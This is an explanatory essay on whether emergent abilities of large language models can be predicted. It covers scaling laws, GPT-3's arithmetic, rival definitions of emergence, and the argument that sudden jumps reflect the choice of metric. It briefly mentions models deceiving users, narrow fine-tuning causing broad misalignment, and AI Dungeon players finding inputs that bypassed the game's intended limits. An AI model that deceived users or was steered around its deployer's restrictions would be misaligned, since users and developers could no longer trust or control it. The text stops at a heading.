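# Can Large AI Systems Be Understood Well Enough to Predict Their Emergent Behaviour?

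## What emergent behaviour is and what predicting it means

In artificial intelligence, emergent behaviour is anything a trained system does that its designers did not specify. It includes useful skills, such as arithmetic in a program built to continue text, and unwelcome habits, such as deceiving users. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on one very broad task and then find out, often by testing them, what else they can do. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict such behaviour, and about whether predicting it requires understanding what happens inside the models.

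### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most language models are transformers, a design built around components called attention heads. These determine which earlier words the network draws on at each point in the text. For example, one head might link a pronoun to the name it stands for.

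Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer starts with random parameters and runs an enormous quantity of text through the network. At each position the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made that token likelier. The quantity that shrinks in this process is the loss, the average error of the predictions:

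L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity would be 4, meaning each prediction is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

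The random starting point comes from a seed, a number that the programmer gives to a random-number generator. Two training runs with the same data, code and model size but different seeds end up with different parameters, and occasionally with different abilities.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes an unreliable assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into a product by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and so makes similar outputs more likely.

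No one writes a procedure for adding two numbers at any stage of development. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this point in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that the various methods used in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" what a text predictor has already picked up from its data, although from afar the result can look like older software, with a separate technique for each capability. Developers set the conditions of learning by choosing the architecture, the text and the rewards. If the network contains a procedure for addition, it formed during training and is spread over unlabelled parameters.

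### Smooth loss, abrupt abilities

When developers increase parameters, training text and computing power together, the loss falls roughly along a power law, known as a scaling law. It has the form L ≈ a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and researchers fit the constants a and b to models they have already trained. Each doubling of C multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Scaling laws summarise observations, and although theorists have proposed explanations for them, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns against treating them as inviolable principles.

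Loss that falls smoothly with scale need not fall at a steady pace over the years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 base models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then, from February 2026, by about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster. The paper plots loss against date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to computing power, so the acceleration does not by itself contradict any scaling law. But nobody could have predicted the loss of late 2026 by extending the previous years' trend over time.

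Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out most of what people want to know. Three-digit addition became the standard illustration. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave eight models of increasing size 2,000 random problems of each type and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. With fifty worked examples in the prompt, the four largest models scored as follows:

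| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 9% | under 1% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80% |

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that accuracy on three-digit addition stays near zero as model size grows over several orders of magnitude, then climbs steeply. Later surveys usually give the figures as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities gives a threshold of 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 175 billion for four- and five-digit sums.

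This famous example is real but limited. Brown and colleagues had no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is a line between two points. In the same paper, performance on most of the word-unscrambling tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The threshold also depended on the model as well as the task. LaMDA, a Google model, began to do well on a similar arithmetic test only at 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues themselves wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability", since better data or better training can lower it.

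That has since happened. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with no fine-tuning for arithmetic, and found that they got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. The GPT-3 figures still illustrate the problem, but they are no guide to what a model of a given size can do today.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while a skill appears abruptly because the loss averages over all the text in the sample, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of it. A model can go from failing at them to mastering them while the average barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature next Tuesday. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that part of the abruptness may also come from all-or-nothing marking, though others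 dispute how much of it that explains.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The term "emergence" came to AI from physics. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson argued in his essay "More Is Different" that knowing the laws of elementary particles isn't enough to work out everything else. In large aggregates, he wrote, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and these need research of their own. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes this passage before a long list of later definitions. Fifty years after Anderson's essay, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used "emergence" in AI for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale, whether gradual or sudden, and reserved "phase transition" for the sudden cases.

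Wei and colleagues took their general definition from Steinhardt and narrowed it, calling an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They added that performance should stay near chance up to some critical scale and then rise well above it. They called this pattern a phase transition, which removed the distinction Steinhardt had drawn. The narrower definition became widely used. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper. From here on, "emergent ability" means an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

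Many writers use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model can do without explicit training, whether or not the ability appears suddenly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) found the term used this way for analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and the formation of internal "world models". This definition is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as explicit training. The web is full of sums, and a network that predicts text well has to predict what comes after an equals sign. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions they had tested it on and found only 17. They also noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating and had probably not memorised the answers. Whether it learned to add without explicit training depends partly on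 how one describes pretraining.

Krakauer and his co-authors want to reserve the word "emergence" for its meaning in their field, complexity science. There, a system shows emergence when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible and still predicts what the system will do. Water is the kind of example they have in mind. Engineers could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule, but in practice they use fluid dynamics, which needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Replacing many small details with a few summary variables that still predict the system's behaviour is called coarse-graining. It doesn't require a jump, and a jump on a benchmark isn't evidence that it has happened. Krakauer and his co-authors set out five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence. They also complain that almost all the writing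 on language models leaves out Anderson's actual argument, which was about these higher-level descriptions.

Addition in GPT-3 was emergent in two senses, because nobody had specifically trained for it and it appeared steeply with scale. We can't tell from either fact whether the network had come to work in a way that permits a shorter description. That requires looking inside the network, as *Modular Arithmetic* did with later models. It reports separate pathways for separate digit positions, so the models seem to work out a sum digit by digit. A handful of pathways in place of billions of parameters is at least the right sort of description, but to count as emergence in the complexity-science sense, it would also have to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

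### Four things one might want to predict

"Predictable" is about as hard to define as "emergent". A company about to spend heavily on a larger model wants to know beforehand what that model will be able to do. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, described such companies as "buying a mystery box" because they could be confident of getting valuable new capabilities but could say little about which ones.

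Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, misjudged what scale alone could do on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, at least when given a single example first. They suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that Google later scaled up a model of the same one-directional type, PaLM, which beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign.

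Forecasters can also try to predict when an ability will appear during training, which means following a single network as it learns rather than comparing finished networks of different sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) did this for copying a string of text and three other simple tasks. The abilities appeared abruptly, at different points in training depending on the network's random starting values. Each appeared when the network learned at least one attention pattern that the task needs. Transplanting the learned patterns into an earlier saved copy of the network could make the ability appear sooner, which is good evidence that the lack of those patterns had been delaying it. Larger models gained the abilities sooner and from more of the random starting values. Forecasters could therefore watch for these patterns, but if a pattern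 and its ability appear together, this may give little warning.

After training, predicting a model's behaviour means predicting what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Measured ability depends heavily on the prompt. The same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got 34% of three-digit additions right with no worked example, 66% with one and 80% with fifty. Users also try things that developers did not plan for. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. No test at launch could cover the whole range of possible inputs to AI Dungeon, or to any other system that accepts free text.

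Fine-tuning, or further training, meant to change one behaviour in a model may also change others. Berti and colleagues report that training on a narrow task can produce misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, well outside that task. Whether fine-tuning helps or harms performance can also depend on the model's size. In an experiment that Wei and colleagues review, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved performance only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon achieved the improvement in smaller models of a different design, so this threshold, too, was less fixed than it first looked.

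Being able to make one of these forecasts only partly helps with the others. A developer who fits curves to small models may predict the next model's test scores correctly and still have no idea what players of a game will get it to do. Someone who has worked out how a trained network does addition may be able to predict which untried sums it will get wrong, but not the model size at which the next ability will appear. The main views on whether emergent behaviour is predictable differ partly because their proponents have different forecasts in mind, and some of the evidence one side brings against another concerns a forecast the other side was not discussing.

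## The view that emergent behaviour must be classified and explained first

Anyone who forecasts an emergent behaviour has to say what the behaviour is, and a number of researchers think the field has skipped this step. They see little point in asking whether the next model will have an emergent ability, or in warning the public about one, until someone has established what kind of phenomenon it is and what inside the network produces it.

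No single author defends the whole position, but one can piece it together from several. It runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers use the word "emergence" for several different phenomena.
2. These phenomena can look alike from outside, so outputs and test scores alone don't show which of them has occurred.
3. What follows from a claim of emergence, such as whether the ability will hold up on new inputs, depends on which phenomenon it is.
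4. Claims about emergent behaviour therefore lack solid grounds until researchers have sorted the phenomena and found their causes inside the network.

The first premise is the easiest to support. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four senses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. One is a property that nobody explicitly trained the model to have, and another, nearly the opposite, is a property that the model learned from its training data. Rogers (2025), in *Part 2. Facts on LLMs*, reported a survey of 220 language-processing researchers and doctoral students. Most took "emergence" to mean roughly generalization, and most did not believe in it.

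Two networks can illustrate the second premise, one that has memorised the answers to a thousand sums and another that can add. Both get full marks on those sums. A sudden jump in marks is no better as evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its final control loop, and that nobody would call the resulting leap in performance emergence.

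The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which gets the least discussion. This premise matters most where people want to act on the claims. Daria Kim argues in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024) that analysis of the legal and ethical consequences should build on "a credible explanatory account of the underlying technological phenomena", partly because talk of emergence so easily leads to talk of machines with minds of their own.

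### The Newformer

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, make the case for classification with a thought experiment. An industry lab releases a new kind of model, the Newformer. It has no attention heads, and some of its parts are not differentiable, so the usual way of nudging parameters in a helpful direction would not work on them. It beats every transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks, and independent labs confirm the results. The make-up of its training data is public, but nobody, including the lab that built it, can afford to train it again. Smaller versions don't show the same interesting behaviour. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer ask how anyone should study such a model.

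Most of what researchers have learned about the insides of transformers would be useless here. A milder version of this happened when transformers replaced LSTMs, the networks behind many earlier leading language models. LSTMs read a text one step at a time and keep a running memory. Researchers had learned to visualise the gates that control this memory, but transformers have no such gates, so the technique did not carry over. Holtzman and colleagues say that the field moved on without a theory of how LSTM language models had worked.

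Questions about behaviour still apply to the Newformer, because researchers can ask them without referring to any component. For example, they can ask whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, how many worked examples it needs to perform a task at its best, and whether it tends to copy the original when a user wants a paraphrase.

Benchmarks don't answer these questions either, because a benchmark measures how well a model does something its designers already had in mind. GPT-2 would write a summary if a user put "TL;DR" after an article. People found this by reading what the model wrote, and it is hard to see how they could have found it by comparing scores. A model can also score well for doing the wrong thing. Image-captioning systems used to mention objects that were not in the picture, and they scored higher on the standard metrics for it because the invented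 captions were closer to the phrasing of the reference captions.

### What counts as a behaviour

Holtzman and colleagues give "behaviour" a precise meaning. They treat the model as a function M that takes an input from a set X and some randomness from a set R, and returns an output in a set Y:

M : X × R → Y

A behaviour is a simpler function that takes the same input and returns features of the output:

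B : X → F

For a model that draws pictures from text, B might return the probability that the picture will contain a dog. For a language model, it might say yes or no to whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. So a behaviour, in this sense, is already a small forecast. Its value is the mutual information between the forecast and what the model actually does:

I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X))

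H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record an output. Suppose a model always gives one of four equally common replies, two in French and two in English. Recording a reply takes 2 bits. If a rule correctly predicts the reply's language from the prompt, two candidates remain and recording the reply takes only 1 more bit, so the rule saves 1 bit.

This measure has an obvious flaw, which the paper deals with. If the model uses no randomness, the behaviour with the highest score is a copy of the model itself, and it explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also count the length of the description. The best behaviour is the one that minimises

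|C(B)| + α · H(M(X,R) | B(X))

where |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, the second term is the uncertainty it leaves, and α sets how much that uncertainty matters. A short rule that predicts a good deal beats a long one that predicts slightly more. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by coarse-graining, except that here the short description covers the model's outputs and says nothing about its parts.

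The value of a rule also depends on the inputs one expects. If every possible string of characters is equally likely, nearly all inputs are gibberish, and a rule has to predict what the model does with gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues call this the "mechanistic distribution" and regard rules that do well on it as closer to reverse engineering. Most behaviours that people can name would do badly on this distribution, because they are rules about the sort of text that people write.

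Mutual information also poses a difficulty for anyone worried about rare and harmful behaviour, because it counts bits without regard to their importance. A yes-or-no rule that answers "yes" for one prompt in a thousand provides at most about 0.011 bits per prompt, however serious the behaviour it predicts. A rule about the model's punctuation could easily provide more. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which features of the output matter, and Holtzman and colleagues do speak of predicting the aspects of text "we care about". But then people have already done much of the classifying, by judging what is important, before they calculate any mutual information.

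### Copying, from benchmark to component

Their main example is copying, the reproduction of a string that appears earlier in the text. They tell it as a somewhat idealised investigation:

- Benchmark: transformers score higher than other models on GEM, a set of text-generation tests.
- Skill: the advantage is largest on tasks that resemble summarising.
- Behaviour: in the outputs, transformers handle new names correctly. An article may mention a person who appears nowhere in the training data, and a summary has to reproduce that name, so the model must be copying it.
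- Learned structure: researchers then look for the point at which networks acquire the ability to copy, and find particular attention heads that do it.
- Elements: these heads consist of ordinary parameters and arithmetic, which everybody understands already.

The investigation then moves from mechanisms back to skills and benchmarks. Studying the copying heads led researchers to induction heads, which perform a more general kind of copying. These seem to help a model with another skill, learning a task from examples in its prompt, which in turn explains better scores on another group of benchmarks.

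Researchers would probably not have noticed the copying if they had looked only at summarising scores, and they would not have known what to look for if they had started from the parameters. Holtzman and colleagues compare starting from the parameters to doing organic chemistry without any knowledge of biology. As an example of how this can go wrong, they cite several teams who noticed that the internal vectors of large language models mostly point in similar directions. The teams tried to repair what they took to be a defect, without knowing which behaviour, if any, it affected. Later work suggested that the property might be harmless or even helpful.

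Copying also shows the value of behavioural categories, because the category still applied when network designs changed. Engineers had built a special copying mechanism into some earlier networks to improve their summaries, whereas transformers learned to copy without one. Researchers also observed copying in LSTMs, which an explanation in terms of attention heads would not have covered.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that the attention patterns behind copying and similar skills were often spread over several heads, so an explanation that ends in a single "copying head" can be too simple.

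### Why Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside

Holtzman and colleagues use "emergent" for any behaviour of the whole system that is hard to predict from the workings of its parts. Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter test, and their five conditions, at least some of which should hold, supply it:

1. Scaling: with more components of the same general kind, the system takes on a new internal organisation that allows a shorter description.
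2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again allows a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or more cheaply.
4. Novel bases: it finds a new set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
5. Generalization: what it has acquired in one task serves it in different ones.

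The first four largely concern the inside of the system. This follows from a distinction between two kinds of complex system. In a "knowledge-out" system, complicated behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Water is an example, since it forms waves without anyone adjusting each molecule. In a "knowledge-in" system, the complexity comes from outside. Organisms, brains and economies take in structure from complicated surroundings, and language models take it in from text.

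Complicated behaviour in a knowledge-out system needs explaining because nothing so complicated went in. Training a language model, by contrast, adjusts every parameter individually, on text that contains a large share of what people have written down, so it is hard to say which of the model's abilities should surprise anyone. Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the network has an internal variable for every regularity in its data. Such a network would perform very well but have no short description, and an observer who saw only its answers could not tell it from a network that had found a compact set of principles.

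They also argue that a steep line on a chart of model performance only loosely resembles a phase transition. Temperature is a single quantity, and a physicist can raise it and watch water boil. "Scale" on such a chart stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a mass of human text, or both.

Krakauer and colleagues apply this test to particular cases. They reject double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows, because ordinary linear regression can do the same. They accept an emergent capability in unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a type of network common in image recognition, where the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights. They call emergence "possible" in a small transformer that was trained on moves in the board game Othello and seems to form an internal picture of the board.

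The words "at least some" make the framework imprecise. The paper doesn't specify how many conditions are enough, or how much shorter a description has to be, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether its behaviour is emergent.

### Three phenomena, sorted three ways

Rogers and Luccioni go about classification differently. They ask what writers mean by the word and whether anything fits the meaning. Their four senses are:

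- a property for which nobody explicitly trained the model;
- a property that the model learned from its pretraining data;
- an emergent ability as Wei and colleagues define it, by model size;
- a version of the same thing in which the property must also appear sharply and at an unforeseeable size.

They object to each. Learning from data is simply what training is for. A larger model may do better on a test because it has more room to store training text that resembles the test. There are also too few models of intermediate size to establish sharpness.

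They read the remaining category, properties without explicit training, in two ways. The first is that the model never saw any data for the property. They knew of no evidence that such properties exist, because nobody had a method for tracing an output back to everything in the training text that could have supported it. The second is that the training text included relevant data without the developers knowing. Their example is the ChatGPT of 2023, which produced plausible but often illegal chess moves. They remark that counting this as emergence would make training a language model a very expensive way to find out what is on the web, which is full of chess transcripts.

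Rogers later showed how hard it is to apply the "never saw any data" test. GPT-3 could translate from French, but whether that counts as emergent depends on whether the test requires training text with no word lists, no translated texts, or no French at all. Each choice gives a different definition of emergence.

Berti and colleagues have moved their survey towards the complexity-science view since Krakauer and colleagues criticised an earlier version. The revised version adopts the critics' criterion and turns it into three questions about any ability. Does a low-dimensional circuit, meaning one with few variables, track it? Does intervening on that circuit change the behaviour? Does the circuit screen off the weights, so that someone who knows its state learns nothing more from the individual parameters? Most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' list remain untested on these questions.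 The survey judges abilities by this new criterion but still uses Wei and colleagues' definition to decide which ones to review.

The table applies the three schemes to addition in GPT-3, chess in ChatGPT and copying in transformers. Only the remarks on chess in the second column come from the people who proposed the schemes.

| Phenomenon | Rogers and Luccioni: which senses fit? | Berti and colleagues: what do we know of the circuit? | Krakauer and colleagues: is it emergent? |
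|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Absent in smaller models: yes in 2020, but later small models can add. No relevant data: unproven | Nothing for GPT-3; researchers have found separate pathways for digits in later models | Undecided. The jump in accuracy doesn't count |
| Chess moves (ChatGPT, 2023) | Learned from data: yes. Developers unaware: arguably. No relevant data: no | Nothing; outsiders can't inspect the model | Doubtful. Illegal moves suggest that it had no compact model of the rules |
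| Copying (transformers) | No explicit training: yes. No relevant data: no, since ordinary text repeats itself constantly | Attention patterns track it, and transplanting them can bring it on sooner. Screening off: open | The best candidate of the three, since one mechanism serves many tasks |

Addition is the standard example of emergence defined by scale, but whether it meets a definition based on mechanism is undecided. Copying has the best mechanistic evidence, but it fits the scale definition poorly because some smaller models also learn it. Chess counts as emergent mainly in a sense that Rogers and Luccioni mention in order to mock.

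Philosophers' distinctions don't help much with this sorting. Kim distinguishes strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that its parts don't supply, from weak emergence, in which everything at the higher level comes from the organisation of the parts. On Kim's account, the predictive capacity of neural networks is weakly emergent, which seems right. This is a useful reply to talk of machine personalities, but it doesn't separate addition, chess and copying, which are all weakly emergent.

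### Taxonomies from 2026

More recent schemes divide the subject along yet other lines. The most ambitious comes from Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They start from the same complaint, that without a shared criterion nobody can compare claims of emergence or even dispute them properly, and they propose a measure. The information that two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, carry about an outcome Y has four components:

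I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either part of a system alone, while synergistic information is available only from both parts together. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, seeing one gives you no information about whether they match, but seeing both gives you the answer. That one bit of information is therefore entirely synergistic. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

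This is more definite than "at least some of five conditions", and researchers have applied it to language models. Riedl and Rosas summarise work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who measured the activity of attention heads in several models and found synergy concentrated in the middle layers. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. Disabling the synergistic heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones.

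The definition still leaves several choices to the researcher. There are only three equations for the four components, so the researcher has to choose a definition for one of them, and the proposals in the literature rest on partly incompatible requirements. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more parts, and the work on language models analysed them in pairs. The researcher also decides what counts as a part and what counts as the outcome. Riedl and Rosas say that their notion, unlike that of Wei and colleagues, does not depend on how performance is scored, but it does if the outcome is a test score. The criterion is also easy to meet, since a single logic gate that compares two bits would pass, though Krakauer and colleagues would hardly accept that as emergence.

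Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, distinguish two kinds of compression. State-space compression occurs when a summary of the network's activity predicts its own future better than the individual units do. Parameter-space compression occurs when networks with different underlying settings arrive at the same representation. They measured both in a network that predicts the next step of simulated chaotic systems. The network has 500 fixed, randomly connected units that feed a small trained layer.

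The two kinds of compression happened at different times. The measure of parameter-space compression rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, where 1 means that no trace of the underlying settings remains, with half of that rise complete by about the eighth pass through the data. The measure of state-space compression first fell, and completed half of its later rise only by about the fortieth pass. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the targets, leaving no real task to learn, much of the early change still happened but the later rise did not. Anyone who took early compression as a sign that the network had learned its task would therefore have been wrong. The state-space measure stayed negative throughout, so only its changes are meaningful. The result comes from one small network, but it suggests that the third of Krakauer and colleagues' conditions covers at least two phenomena.

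Two other schemes from the same year have different starting points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists three causes of an apparent jump: a scoring threshold, a blurred version of the critical behaviour that physicists study, or the formation of a genuine mechanism. Researchers can often check for a scoring threshold by rescoring the same answers, without examining the network's internals. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reserves the word "emergence" for global order that grows from local interactions alone. The paper counts attention as global coordination because it lets distant parts of a text interact directly. By this standard, it is hard to see how any transformer ability could be emergent.

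### Does classification need a mechanism, or come before it?

Holtzman and colleagues want to know what models do before asking how they do it, whereas Krakauer and colleagues won't classify an ability as emergent until somebody has found out how it works. The two demands look circular if combined into one programme.

The history of research on copying suggests that classification and explanation can take turns, with neither having to be finished before the other begins. Researchers started with a rough category based on outputs, which helped them decide where to look for a mechanism. They found induction heads, which turned out to do something broader than reproducing strings, so they revised the category to fit the mechanism. The original argument is more demanding because it makes claims wait until both classification and explanation are complete. The less demanding version seems to me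 more defensible.

The second premise also needs weakening, because outward behaviour can sometimes distinguish phenomena that look alike. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data and studied its mistakes, which gave them good grounds for thinking that it was calculating. If two networks would answer differently on some input, that input is a test that tells them apart, and understanding the mechanism offers a way to find it among an astronomical number of others. If they would answer identically on every input, the difference between them matters only to someone who plans to alter them, for example by further training. That exception is important, since developers alter networks all the time, but it is narrower than the claim that outputs can never settle the matter.

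### Does a strict definition change any forecast?

Classifying a behaviour as emergent or not does not seem, by itself, to help predict what later models will do. If everyone agreed that addition in GPT-3 was never emergent, no one would change their expectations of the next model. Krakauer and colleagues concede that they have no theory of which tasks a language model will master just by getting larger and which require a qualitative change inside it.

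The definitions even disagree about predictability. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the scale-based definition partly on the grounds that one can't easily predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Holtzman and colleagues also make difficulty of prediction part of their definition. Emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense makes a system easier to predict, so finding it would be good news for forecasters rather than the warning it is in Wei's sense. When the word appears in a newspaper, readers can't tell which sense is meant.

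Knowing what kind of phenomenon a behaviour is can still change a forecast, so the third premise holds here. Someone who learns that a network has memorised its sums should expect it to fail on new ones, but should expect it to solve most of them if it turns out to calculate the answers. These forecasts come from the mechanism, and the label "emergent" adds nothing to them.

Riedl and Rosas have tried to derive forecasts directly from a classification. They conjecture that models will fail on tasks that require combining several pieces of information jointly, whether or not people find those tasks hard. They give the example of several models that answered wrongly when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance alone suggests walking, but considering it together with the purpose of the trip shows that the car has to come along. They also conjecture that in grokking,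 where a network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorised its training examples, the balance of information should shift abruptly from redundant to synergistic. Earlier work by Clauw and colleagues partly supports this. If such conjectures prove correct, they will be the best argument yet for classifying first, because the classification could then be used to predict something about models that nobody has tested.

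Classifying and explaining emergent behaviour first would also take a long time. Holtzman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, even if all progress stopped, it would take decades to catalogue the general principles of behaviour in the models already released. Few people who have to make decisions can wait that long, and some forecasting methods don't require such a catalogue. Rish (2023), in *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, distinguished forecasters who can watch a system learn from those who have no access to it. The first group can look for warning signs, such as early oscillations in the loss that tend to precede grokking. The second group has to fit curves to the system's performance, which doesn't require deciding what kind of phenomenon the curve describes.

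## The view that behaviour can be forecast from outside

Some researchers think emergent abilities seem unpredictable mainly because people have measured them badly. They argue that a developer with a suitable metric, enough test questions and a series of small models can forecast what a larger model will do without looking inside it. Rylan Schaeffer, then a doctoral student at Stanford, made the boldest version of this claim in *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI. He said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

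The paper behind that article, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, makes a more careful claim. Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argue that some reported jumps come from how researchers analysed the results, and they leave open that others may be real.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a correct answer is k tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

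p × p × … × p = pᵏ

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Chance of getting the whole answer right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Both increases in p are the same size, but the first adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score and the second adds 42. The number of wrong tokens falls by one each time.

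The smooth rise in p, the probability of getting a token right, comes from the scaling laws. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative, then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs gradually towards 1 as the model grows. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use this formula only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. When adding numbers, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits.

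Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps for a different reason. The usual rule gives full marks if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and no marks otherwise. If a model's probability for the right option on a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, it goes from no marks to full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

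Tests with few questions make the problem worse. A model with p = 0.2 gets about one in 3,000 five-token answers right. On a test of a hundred questions it will almost certainly score zero, so it will look the same as a model with no ability.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and his co-authors first re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked four models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored by accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got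 longer, as pᵏ predicts.

The largest model here had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and that gap weakens the evidence for both a jump and a smooth curve. Berti and colleagues add that the plot with the extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. If a jump came from the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and his co-authors found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In a list that Wei labelled by hand, exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Google's LaMDA models jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice rule, but those jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

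The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff in the automatic part of the survey. By their account, a model family's scores counted as a jump only if their range was more than 100 times the median step between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, so they would not count. Wei's hand-labelled list does not depend on this cutoff.

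For the third test, the Stanford group deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a sequence correctly. So the choice of metric alone can create a jump, though we can't tell from this which jumps in language models arose that way.

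### From compute to loss to test score

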